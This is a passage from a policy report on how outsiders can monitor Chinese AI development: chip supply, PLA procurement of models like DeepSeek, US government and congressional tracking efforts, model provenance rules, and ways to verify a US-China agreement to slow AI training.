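The shortage has also increased the number of chip suppliers a monitor must follow. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market, so the effective number of suppliers was at most about 1.2. In 2025 Chinese makers had 41%, and Huawei about half of that, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cited. If one treats all foreign chips as Nvidia's and divides the Chinese share not held by Huawei equally among nine makers, the effective number rises to 2.5. A monitor could once learn most of what it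 needed from the accounts of one American company. Imports are the part of the total that outsiders can count most accurately, and that part will shrink as China replaces them with its own chips.

A shortage of chips is more helpful to a monitor who cares only about the largest training runs. A company with only a few thousand chips could not finish a run of 10²⁶ operations soon enough to be useful, so the monitor would have fewer developers to watch for as long as chips were scarce and renting them abroad was difficult. If the limit were low enough to include a model like V3, the monitor would have to watch all the smaller developers too.

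## Chinese military purchases of AI

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buys AI from more than a thousand organisations, most of which have never trained a leading model. Even a complete record of who owns China's chips would not show who uses the models trained on them. Foreign analysts track the PLA's purchases through documents that it and its suppliers publish.

### Tenders, awards and patents

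The PLA publishes many of its requests because it wants bids from commercial firms that have not worked with it before, and it has to describe what it needs to attract them. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List*, written for Georgetown's CSET. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to find American ships and submarines or to generate deepfakes. The military's wish for competing suppliers therefore gives outsiders public information to study, as competition between developers does.

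| Record | What it usually contains | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for proposals, or tender | The task, technical requirements, budget and deadline | Whether anyone can meet the requirements |
| Award notice | The product, the winner, often the price and up to three bidders | Whether the product was delivered and works |
| Patent application | A method, its inventors and often the models it builds on | Whether anyone uses the method |
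| Supplier's publicity and accounts | Products, claimed customers and revenue | Whether the claims are true |

Military AI makes up a small share of these records. An earlier study, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records published in 2020.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a larger study of award notices, used lists of Chinese keywords and an OpenAI language model to decide which notices were about AI. A person settled the cases where the two methods disagreed. The study defines AI broadly enough to include drones, virtual reality and data processing, so a company can win an "AI-related" contract without training a model or even using a language model.

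### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The notices named 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two.

| Type of repeat winner | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
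| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

Private firms won the most contracts, but state-owned companies received 63% of the total value awarded to the 338 organisations. The number of contracts won by state-owned companies is an estimate based on their total value, their average value and the share of notices without a price. Eleven of the top 15 winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 92 contracts and the electronics group CETC with 90.

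The often-quoted finding that almost three-quarters of suppliers are private applies only to suppliers that won more than one contract. Another 1,222 organisations won a single contract each, about 43% of the total, and the researchers did not classify them. "Private" means only that a company does not report state ownership on its website. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, counts as private although a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. Sichuan Tengden might have counted as state-linked under the broad definition that Trivium used for the service register.

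The military's AI suppliers are far less concentrated than China's leading AI developers. Contract counts imply that the effective number of suppliers is roughly 250, compared with 5.8 for the organisations behind China's notable models. The number of effective suppliers would be lower if measured by contract value, because state companies win the biggest contracts.

A list of known military institutions would also miss some suppliers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates Chinese universities by their links to the military. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, it rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low risk. Its tracker did not include the other eight. One of them, Beijing University of Technology, won three contracts, including one for hardware to help swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

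The repeat winners are also distributed differently from commercial AI companies. Sichuan and Shaanxi, inland provinces with large arms industries, together have 50 of them, while Zhejiang, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, has five. A monitor who searched only the five provinces that dominate the service register would miss many military suppliers.

Most of the private suppliers are small. At least 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, which is the amount that shareholders have committed to invest and a crude measure of a company's means. Few firms of this size could pay for the research behind a frontier model, but they can download one.

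### How DeepSeek's models spread

A supplier can copy an open-weight model to its own servers or the customer's and train it further on specialised material. The model's developer does not have to take part or even know about it.

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes several examples, drawing on procurement records, patents, military newspapers, academic papers and contractors' publicity. In 2024 researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities reported that they had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama for military open-source intelligence, though this does not show that Meta works for the PLA.

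A research institute of the state arms maker NORINCO filed a patent application that October describing how such an adaptation could work. The institute starts with ChatGLM, a family of open models from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. It collects material from public sources, informants, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical studies of weapons. It organises this material into nine datasets, from which it builds two more. Military specialists check one of these, which is used to adjust the model. The other is continuously updated with the latest intelligence, so the model can use new information without further training. Prepared instructions give the model a role, such as intelligence collector or policy adviser.

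DeepSeek's models spread quickly through this system. The first military or defence-industry procurement document Haver found that mentioned DeepSeek dates from February 2025, within weeks of R1's release. By late May there were more than 150 references to DeepSeek, more than to ChatGLM or Qwen, though some documents appeared more than once, so the number of purchases was lower. Taiwan News reported that autumn that Reuters had counted only about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated bodies that mentioned DeepSeek in 2025. The counts differ too much to measure how widely the PLA used DeepSeek, but both show that military buyers were asking for it.

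TRS, a software company that sells intelligence tools, was one likely route for DeepSeek's models to reach the PLA. TRS says it adopted a DeepSeek model as the basis of its own in April 2024, nine months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, and later added R1. It lists "multiple defense departments" and two military universities among the customers for its intelligence model. Another contractor, DataExa, used ChatGLM for the chatbot in its "Tianji" military model and filed a patent application for a method that starts from Qwen. A monitor would have learned more about what the PLA could do with DeepSeek's models in 2025 from TRS's annual report than from anything DeepSeek published.

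In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military, according to a headline listed by the Hoover Institution. That may be true, but a tender that mentions DeepSeek is poor evidence for it, because the buyer or a contractor could have installed the model without the company's help. Better evidence would be a contract awarded to DeepSeek itself, a joint patent, or an agreement for its engineers to adapt or maintain the model.

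Publishing a model's weights makes the model easier to test but its users harder to identify. A developer can see requests to its own service, but it receives no data from a copy on a closed military network, so it could not report that use to a monitor even if it wanted to. Blacklisting companies does not solve this problem. The US Defense Department put Alibaba and Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, according to Asia Times, but a contractor can still use Alibaba's Qwen without the company's involvement.

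### The allegations about Zhipu

The November 2026 report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China alleges closer contact between a developer and the military in its annex on Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for cyber operations. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August.

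If the account is accurate, the visits are stronger evidence of a relationship than a tender that mentions a Zhipu model, because the unit did not need to visit Zhipu's offices to get weights that anyone could download. The unit's members might have wanted technical help, a customised model or early access to a new one. They might also have been ordinary customers, or have come to ask about security. ChinaTechNews notes that the subject of the discussions is undisclosed, so the visits alone do not prove that Zhipu supplied anything to the unit.

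Also in August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which is unusually good at building cyberattacks. The timing makes the allegation more worrying, but it is as consistent with a visit by people interested in a new public model as with secret cooperation.

Outsiders cannot fully check the committees' evidence because the investigation drew partly on classified briefings and the report has a classified annex. The committees also want Washington to restrict Chinese models in federal contract work and critical infrastructure, which gives them a reason to stress military links. ChinaTechNews includes no response from Zhipu. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, restricting the company's access to American technology and alleging that it had helped the Chinese military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

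ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese military buyers sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, and that the military had explored using Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated networks to write software and run AI agents. Other procurement documents concerned medical records.

The report also cites plans for cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. The ranges would have functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* quotes the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice by a military unit in Anhui, which wanted a range that worked with DeepSeek and other large models. The two accounts may concern one project, related projects, or buyers who copied standard wording. A monitor who counted both without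 comparing the original notices could count one purchase twice.

### Records that disappear

The original documents have become harder to compare. Probasco and colleagues write that the requests they studied are "no longer accessible online". Because of this and the documents' sensitivity, they quote from them without giving references and invite readers with questions to contact them. Haver also cites procurement documents that Recorded Future holds privately. Readers therefore have to trust the researchers' selection and, in most cases, their translation.

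Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025. Reuters reported in the Taipei Times (2025) that it found some similar notices but could not verify all of those Cheung had seen.

Probasco and colleagues do not say why the requests disappeared. The PLA may have removed them because foreigners were reading them, as happened with some Chinese academic databases, or the websites may routinely delete old notices. If the PLA is restricting access deliberately, its tenders will attract fewer new suppliers, though it could limit this effect by showing them only to registered Chinese companies.

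Gaps in the records also make trends hard to interpret. McFaul and colleagues lack a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so they compare only May through December of each year. Awards in those months rose 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. If a similar count fell next year, an analyst would not know whether the PLA was buying less AI or publishing less about it. Saving notices as they appear would at least keep records of past purchases available for checking.

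Even before any tightening, the public records left out classified purchases. According to McFaul and colleagues, a company that carries out a public contract well may also receive later work by private invitation. Public notices may therefore show a supplier's first small contract but not the larger ones that follow.

### Requests are not working systems

The same documents can also make the PLA look more capable than it is. CSET found more than 9,000 AI-related requests over two years but only 2,857 award notices. The PLA may not publish every award, so the gap doesn't mean that two-thirds of the projects failed, but a request doesn't guarantee a purchase. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system.

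Among hundreds of likely references to generative AI in military and defence-industry records, Haver also found few attempts to buy it for intelligence work. Three were likely and 15 more were plausible but unconfirmed. One of the three was for a system to detect outbreaks of infectious disease from online data. Haver inferred from a request for an "OpenAI interface" in another tender that the buyer probably wanted OpenAI's technology, but the inference is weak because other developers, including DeepSeek, offer interfaces in the same format.

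Companies that sell to the military have a reason to exaggerate. DataExa claims that its model serves more than 70 military uses. Jing'an said it had used AI to track more than 100 American warships. According to the Daily Herald, the company also published what it called a recording of two American B-2 bombers talking to each other, then deleted it. American officials and former analysts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate stealth communications.

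Company accounts can show how large the sales behind such claims are. TRS's open-source intelligence business had revenue of 25 million yuan (about $3.4 million) in 2024 and gained 90 defence customers. Even if all the revenue came from those new customers, they paid an average of only about $38,000 each, which would buy software licences or a trial but is unlikely to cover a new command system.

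Some Chinese military researchers have doubts about language models. The team that adapted Llama warned that existing models made things up too often for direct use in open-source intelligence. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some powerful institutions support using DeepSeek while others remain sceptical.

Evidence that the military uses a system is much stronger when outsiders can see the equipment. The PLA Rocket Force has flown Sichuan Tengden's TB-001 drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan, so foreign governments do not have to rely on a contract to know that it works. They cannot watch a language model running on a closed network, and would need intercepted communications, an informant or a leaked test result to learn whether it helps an officer plan an operation or an analyst find a target.

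## How the United States government tracks Chinese AI

Several parts of the US government besides the intelligence agencies track Chinese AI. The Commerce Department tests models and traces smuggled chips, and the Pentagon studies how foreign armed forces use AI. In 2026, two congressional committees investigated how American companies use Chinese models.

### The tasks in the Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends gathering and sharing intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". It assigns this work jointly to the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

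The agencies' usual roles suggest how they might divide the work, which the plan does not specify. The intelligence agencies collect secrets, and CAISI tests models. The Energy Department's national laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest supercomputers, so their scientists can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, or whether a developer's account of training it is plausible. The National Security Council coordinates the departments and advises the president. OSTP led the writing of the plan and oversees it, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

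This recommendation has no deadline or budget, and it doesn't name a lead agency, as many of the plan's others do. It appears in a chapter on encouraging Americans to adopt AI, an odd place for an intelligence priority. Related tasks are scattered through the plan.

| Task | Who should do it | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects | The five bodies jointly | Which projects exist and what their developers intend |
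| Test Chinese models for censorship, security flaws and capabilities | CAISI, partly with national security agencies | What the available models can do |
| Assess how widely Americans use foreign AI | CAISI, with national security agencies | Where Chinese models are running |
| Compare how national security institutions use AI | Defense Department, with the Director of National Intelligence | How far the PLA has adopted AI |
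| Find where restricted chips are being diverted | Commerce Department, with intelligence officials | What resources developers have |

The plan also suggests a way to anticipate dangers without monitoring any Chinese developer. It argues that because American models lead, the dangers found in them are likely to show what foreign adversaries will soon have. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 fit this argument. Someone who tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have warned that a Chinese model would probably become about as good at building cyberattacks, without knowing which developer would make it. This approach works equally well for any number of developers, but it would fail if a Chinese developer took the lead or succeeded with a method that American companies had not tried.

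### What the government has done since

CAISI has published assessments of several leading Chinese models, and in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, all already well known, of distillation. The intelligence agencies' yearly threat assessment, released in March, called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how much more the agencies know, so the public record is a poor guide to whether they have carried out the plan's main intelligence task.

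Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the Action Plan. But they noted in July 2025 that no statute established CAISI, and that its survival had been in doubt until about six weeks earlier. They wanted Congress to give it enough resources for its new work.

Congress has passed at least one relevant law, the defence act for 2026, which the president signed in December 2025. It includes a section on a strategy for coordinating and sharing intelligence about critical and emerging technologies (U.S. Congress, 2025). Such a strategy could settle who leads the work, but it is not a regular report on Chinese AI.

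Members of Congress have proposed several reports on Chinese AI. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require one within 180 days and then annually for three years, covering China's advanced AI capabilities and its supply chains. Representative Moylan of Guam proposed a very similar report led by the Commerce Department. Dang's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* describes a draft spending bill that would require a State Department report naming "specific AI leaders" among Chinese companies and assessing China's progress towards AI that improves itself without human help.

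Two other proposals concern the Pentagon. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists a proposal to add progress towards artificial general intelligence to the annual report on China's military. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee would set up a group of analysts to monitor such progress continuously. If Congress adopted all these proposals, at least three departments would write overlapping reports.

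An annual report works well enough for subjects that change slowly, such as chip factories, but less well for naming the leading companies, since a newcomer like Xiaomi can join them within a year. The proposed Pentagon group could react faster, but it might pay too little attention to a phone maker because it would focus on general AI and on military and intelligence uses.

### The House investigation

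In April 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax among the developers involved.

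The investigators requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, they also reviewed internal evaluation records, received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics. They published their 50-page report on 20 November.

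The companies' answers are the most useful new evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.

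Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so a government looking for invoices, contracts or payments to China would have found none. It would also have found no data sent to China, at least from Airbnb, whose models run on American servers.

The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent programmer identified the underlying model. Until then, customers of Anysphere's product Cursor could have used a model built on a Chinese one without knowing it.

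### Why the usual statistics fall short

The committees wanted to know how common such use was, but three companies could not tell them. The committees cited a finding that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year from the leading site for open models. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because Airbnb can serve all its customers with a model downloaded once, while an engineer may download a model, try it for an afternoon and delete it.

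The committees also used data from OpenRouter, the marketplace where Xiaomi and Zhipu had tested their anonymous models. In August 2026, 60% of the token requests it received from America went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter does not record what companies run on their own servers.

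That is true of the amount, but the share could be too high or too low. OpenRouter also misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and its customers want to switch easily between models, often to save money. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Even 80,000 exchanges a day could be a small part of Airbnb's AI use.

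### Finding out what is running

Two of the committees' 12 recommendations address this problem directly. One is a standard for recording a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and what others have done to it. The other is an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product.

These measures suit a field with many developers because the government does not need to know in advance which ones matter. A company would have to list models from obscure start-ups as well as those from Alibaba. An inventory might reveal a developer that no agency had been following.

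The information is hard to keep accurate as models pass from company to company. DoorDash already checks model files with cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. A matching hash shows that a company has an exact copy of a known model, and the government could keep hashes for thousands of models cheaply. But further training changes the weights, so the adapted model's hash no longer matches. An investigator would then need to get the developer's records or compare the two models' weights or behaviour.

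Suppose a model passes through three companies, each of which adapts it and has a 90% chance of correctly telling the next where it came from. The chance that the final customer learns the origin is

0.9³ = 0.729

More than a quarter of such products would carry the wrong label or none, even if every company were fairly conscientious. The 90% figure is hypothetical, but the share of mislabeled products would grow with each company in the chain. Officials would also have to decide how much retraining makes a Chinese model American, and whether to label an American model trained on a Chinese model's answers.

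The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies, under an order made public in October. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to extend this exclusion to other developers. A ban on one company is easy to write, but an agency can get around it by switching to another Chinese developer, such as Moonshot. A ban on all Chinese models would prevent this, but officials cannot enforce it without reliable information about where models come from.

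Three people told Reuters that the Treasury Department and OSTP have discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support. The rule could help the government track the use of these models, but it would be meant to discourage that use, which could make the disclosures less reliable. A company that expects bad publicity has a reason to call a heavily adapted Chinese model its own. It would have less reason to do so if it reported confidentially to CAISI, but customers would not see those reports.

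The committees separately recommended sharing threat information and strengthening defences. They cited public reports that the attacker who breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Victims who share such details can help other banks prepare for the same tool even if nobody identifies the attacker. Sharing information also works when the authorities have never heard of the tool's developer, but only after someone has been attacked.

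### Evidence and politics in the report

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) bases its account of the three companies on their own documents, briefings and written answers. Its broader claims need more caution. The committee headlined its press release with the claim that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The report's foreword accuses Beijing of using "stolen intelligence" to catch up, which goes well beyond what the public evidence on distillation can prove.

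The committees have some evidence that Beijing wants influence through open models. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about creating lasting dependence. These statements show what some officials and scholars hope for, but not that DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes models to gain influence for Beijing. Competition gives both companies strong commercial reasons to publish them anyway.

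The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to set aside $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks. Models are less expensive to replace, however, because removing one such as Qwen requires no work on cell towers. DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could stop most other uses almost immediately. Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The chairmen's claim that models are harder to find than equipment is stronger, because a model can't be seen from the street.

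Uren calls the report "handwavy" about security risks. The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, which he says is true of any AI system. His criticism is a little unfair, because the committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A tester who used only neutral requests would have missed this. Still, the finding does not show that anyone introduced the flaw deliberately.

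Observers also disagree about whether companies take such risks seriously. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says companies will "as always" ignore security to save money (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and allows only secure file formats. Uren finds this reassuring. A company under congressional investigation has a strong incentive to exaggerate its precautions, but the ones DoorDash describes are specific enough for an auditor to check.

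### What is missing?

People who want better tracking of Chinese AI disagree about what the government lacks. The Action Plan gives intelligence agencies the central role in its main monitoring task, and the proposed Pentagon group would work with the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA. The case for more secret collection is strongest for unreleased models and unannounced plans, which public sources can't reliably reveal. But an informant inside DeepSeek would have been little help in predicting Xiaomi's rise. The agencies could cover more developers by concentrating on institutions that deal with all of them, such as China's Commerce Ministry, which now collects registrations from companies that export advanced models.

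Hannas and his Georgetown colleagues wanted a permanent open-source team, with linguists making up more than half of its staff. Oliver Guest of IAPS writes that DeepSeek seemed to catch many policymakers "completely off guard", although its importance had been discussed in open sources months earlier. Reading about one more company costs much less than placing an informant there, so open-source monitoring can more easily cover new companies. It depends on China leaving the material online and on someone in government having the time to read it.

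The House committees put more weight on working with companies. American developers supplied much of the evidence for the distillation advisory, and firms like DoorDash have compared more Chinese models than CAISI has publicly assessed. If companies shared their internal evaluations, CAISI would have a broad, inexpensive survey for choosing which models to test more closely. However, the results would favour the abilities businesses need, so DoorDash would be more likely to notice a model that is excellent at customer service than one that is excellent at designing viruses.

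American data-labelling firms also sell training data directly to Chinese AI laboratories. The committees cite a Forbes report that the firms earn about $500 million a year from these sales. The orders could show which skills several laboratories want to improve before they release any models, which would be rare early evidence of their intentions. But a seller that had to report its customers' orders might soon lose those customers to a Chinese competitor.

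Zilan Qian, whose study of China's service register showed how much public records can reveal, thinks the main problem is how Americans interpret the information they already have. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole country. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. The return of a few famous researchers to China attracts attention, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

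Qian also asked people in Washington how large an American lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Better data could not settle this argument, because no result would change anybody's mind. An agency could reduce the problem by deciding beforehand what evidence would make it raise or lower its estimate of a developer. This is practical for ten companies or fifty, because analysts would apply the same rule to each.

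Even good judgement is less reliable when the evidence changes quickly. In July 2026, after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. British and American tests of Chinese models that year mostly found lags of several months, which supports Qian's complaint about overreaction. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 had surprised specialists too. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on." He may have been referring to Washington's policy as well as China's models.

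### Britain and the European Union

Britain's most visible contribution is UK AISI. Its work with CAISI gives both governments a second assessment of the models they choose to evaluate, but does little to expand the range of models they can choose from.

The European Union relies more on requiring developers to report their models. Under its AI Act, a developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. It has two weeks from the time it meets the threshold or learns that it will. The duty applies to any company, Chinese or not, so officials do not need to start with a list of developers. But estimates from published figures put DeepSeek's V3 at about a third of the threshold and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at about two-thirds, so neither developer would have had to report under this test. The Commission can also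 designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it has to notice them first.

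## Checking a US-Chinese agreement to slow AI development

An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development would have to limit what developers train, including developers that sell nothing abroad. The EU's reporting rule applies only to companies that offer models in Europe, and it does not limit what they build.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. But in a passage quoted by Qian, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because Chinese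 projects that kept going would otherwise overtake them. An agreement with Beijing could remove that limit if Washington could check that Beijing was complying.

### The dialogue announced in September

*世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, describes a US-Chinese meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The current series of AI discussions began in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.

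After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later gave the date as 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have said publicly whether the meeting took place.

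The agenda that officials have described does not include verification. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a Caixin opinion piece two weeks later, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such talks could help negotiators agree on what to test, but they would not give either government access to the other country's unreleased models.

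Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement after the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which military actions count as major (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even with a clear definition, this would be one of the hardest promises to check, because the evidence would be inside closed military networks.

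A slowdown is a more distant prospect. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but there is no public sign that anyone is negotiating a limit on training. Researchers have proposed ways to verify an agreement, but the two countries may never reach one.

### Methods of verification

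Two reports describe verification methods in detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how governments could locate AI chips, confirm that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run, and confirm that a test result belongs to the right model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, divides the inspectors' work into checking that a country's declared activities follow the rules and checking that it has no undeclared ones.

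Both reports are mainly about large projects. Baker and colleagues limit theirs to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips for about 57 days, which would be near the lower edge of that range.

| Method | What it checks | What makes it harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations of data centres | Where a country says its chips are | More sites |
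| Chip tracking | Whether chips have gone missing | More chips and more factories making them |
| Inspections | Whether a site matches its declaration | More sites, then more chips at each |
| Checks on how chips are used | Whether the declared work is genuine | More chips and more separate computing jobs |
| Tests of models | What a developer has built | More developers and more models |
| Intelligence | Whether anyone is hiding a project | More sites and more organisations |
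| Interviews | Whether staff accounts agree | More developers and more staff |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether insiders know of a violation | More developers to reach, and smaller secret teams |

Checking would start with each government declaring its data centres, the chips in them and the large training runs it knew about. The list would be useful even if inspectors didn't believe all of it, because any undeclared data centre would be a violation, whatever it was used for. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

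Chip tracking follows each chip from the factory, or from an initial count, to its data centre. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a hidden building may be hard to find. The number of developers using the chips does not affect the count.

A chip could also help to prove its location by replying to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back, so it is not in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since networks add delays. The method also depends on security that existing chips may lack, and governments would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the chips.

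Inspections need less technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could start this immediately if they allowed the visits, but access would be politically difficult. An American inspector in a Huawei data centre, or a Chinese inspector at OpenAI, would see much that had nothing to do with the agreement.

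Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to determine what the chips are used for. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre records all its work and inspectors check whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain, about an eighth of what DeepSeek reported using for V3.

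A 5% margin for unexplained chip time would be far too large for the whole country. ChinaTalk estimates that China contains the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s, which would provide about 1.3 billion chip-hours every 30 days. Five percent of that is 65 million chip-hours. At V3's efficiency, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 84 million, so the unexplained time would be enough for one such run every 39 days. To keep a year's unexplained time below what one run needs, inspectors would have to account for about 99.5% of all chip-hours. Much of the unexplained time would be due to idle chips or poor records, but inspectors could not assume that.

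A verifier could check records of chip use by repeating part of a declared computation in a data centre that both governments trusted and comparing the results. Power meters could show whether the chips had worked as hard as the records indicated, and network devices could compare the traffic between chips with the declared work. Security features inside the chips could also keep a log. Baker and colleagues think these logs could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the security problems are severe, especially if one country has to trust chips made by the other.

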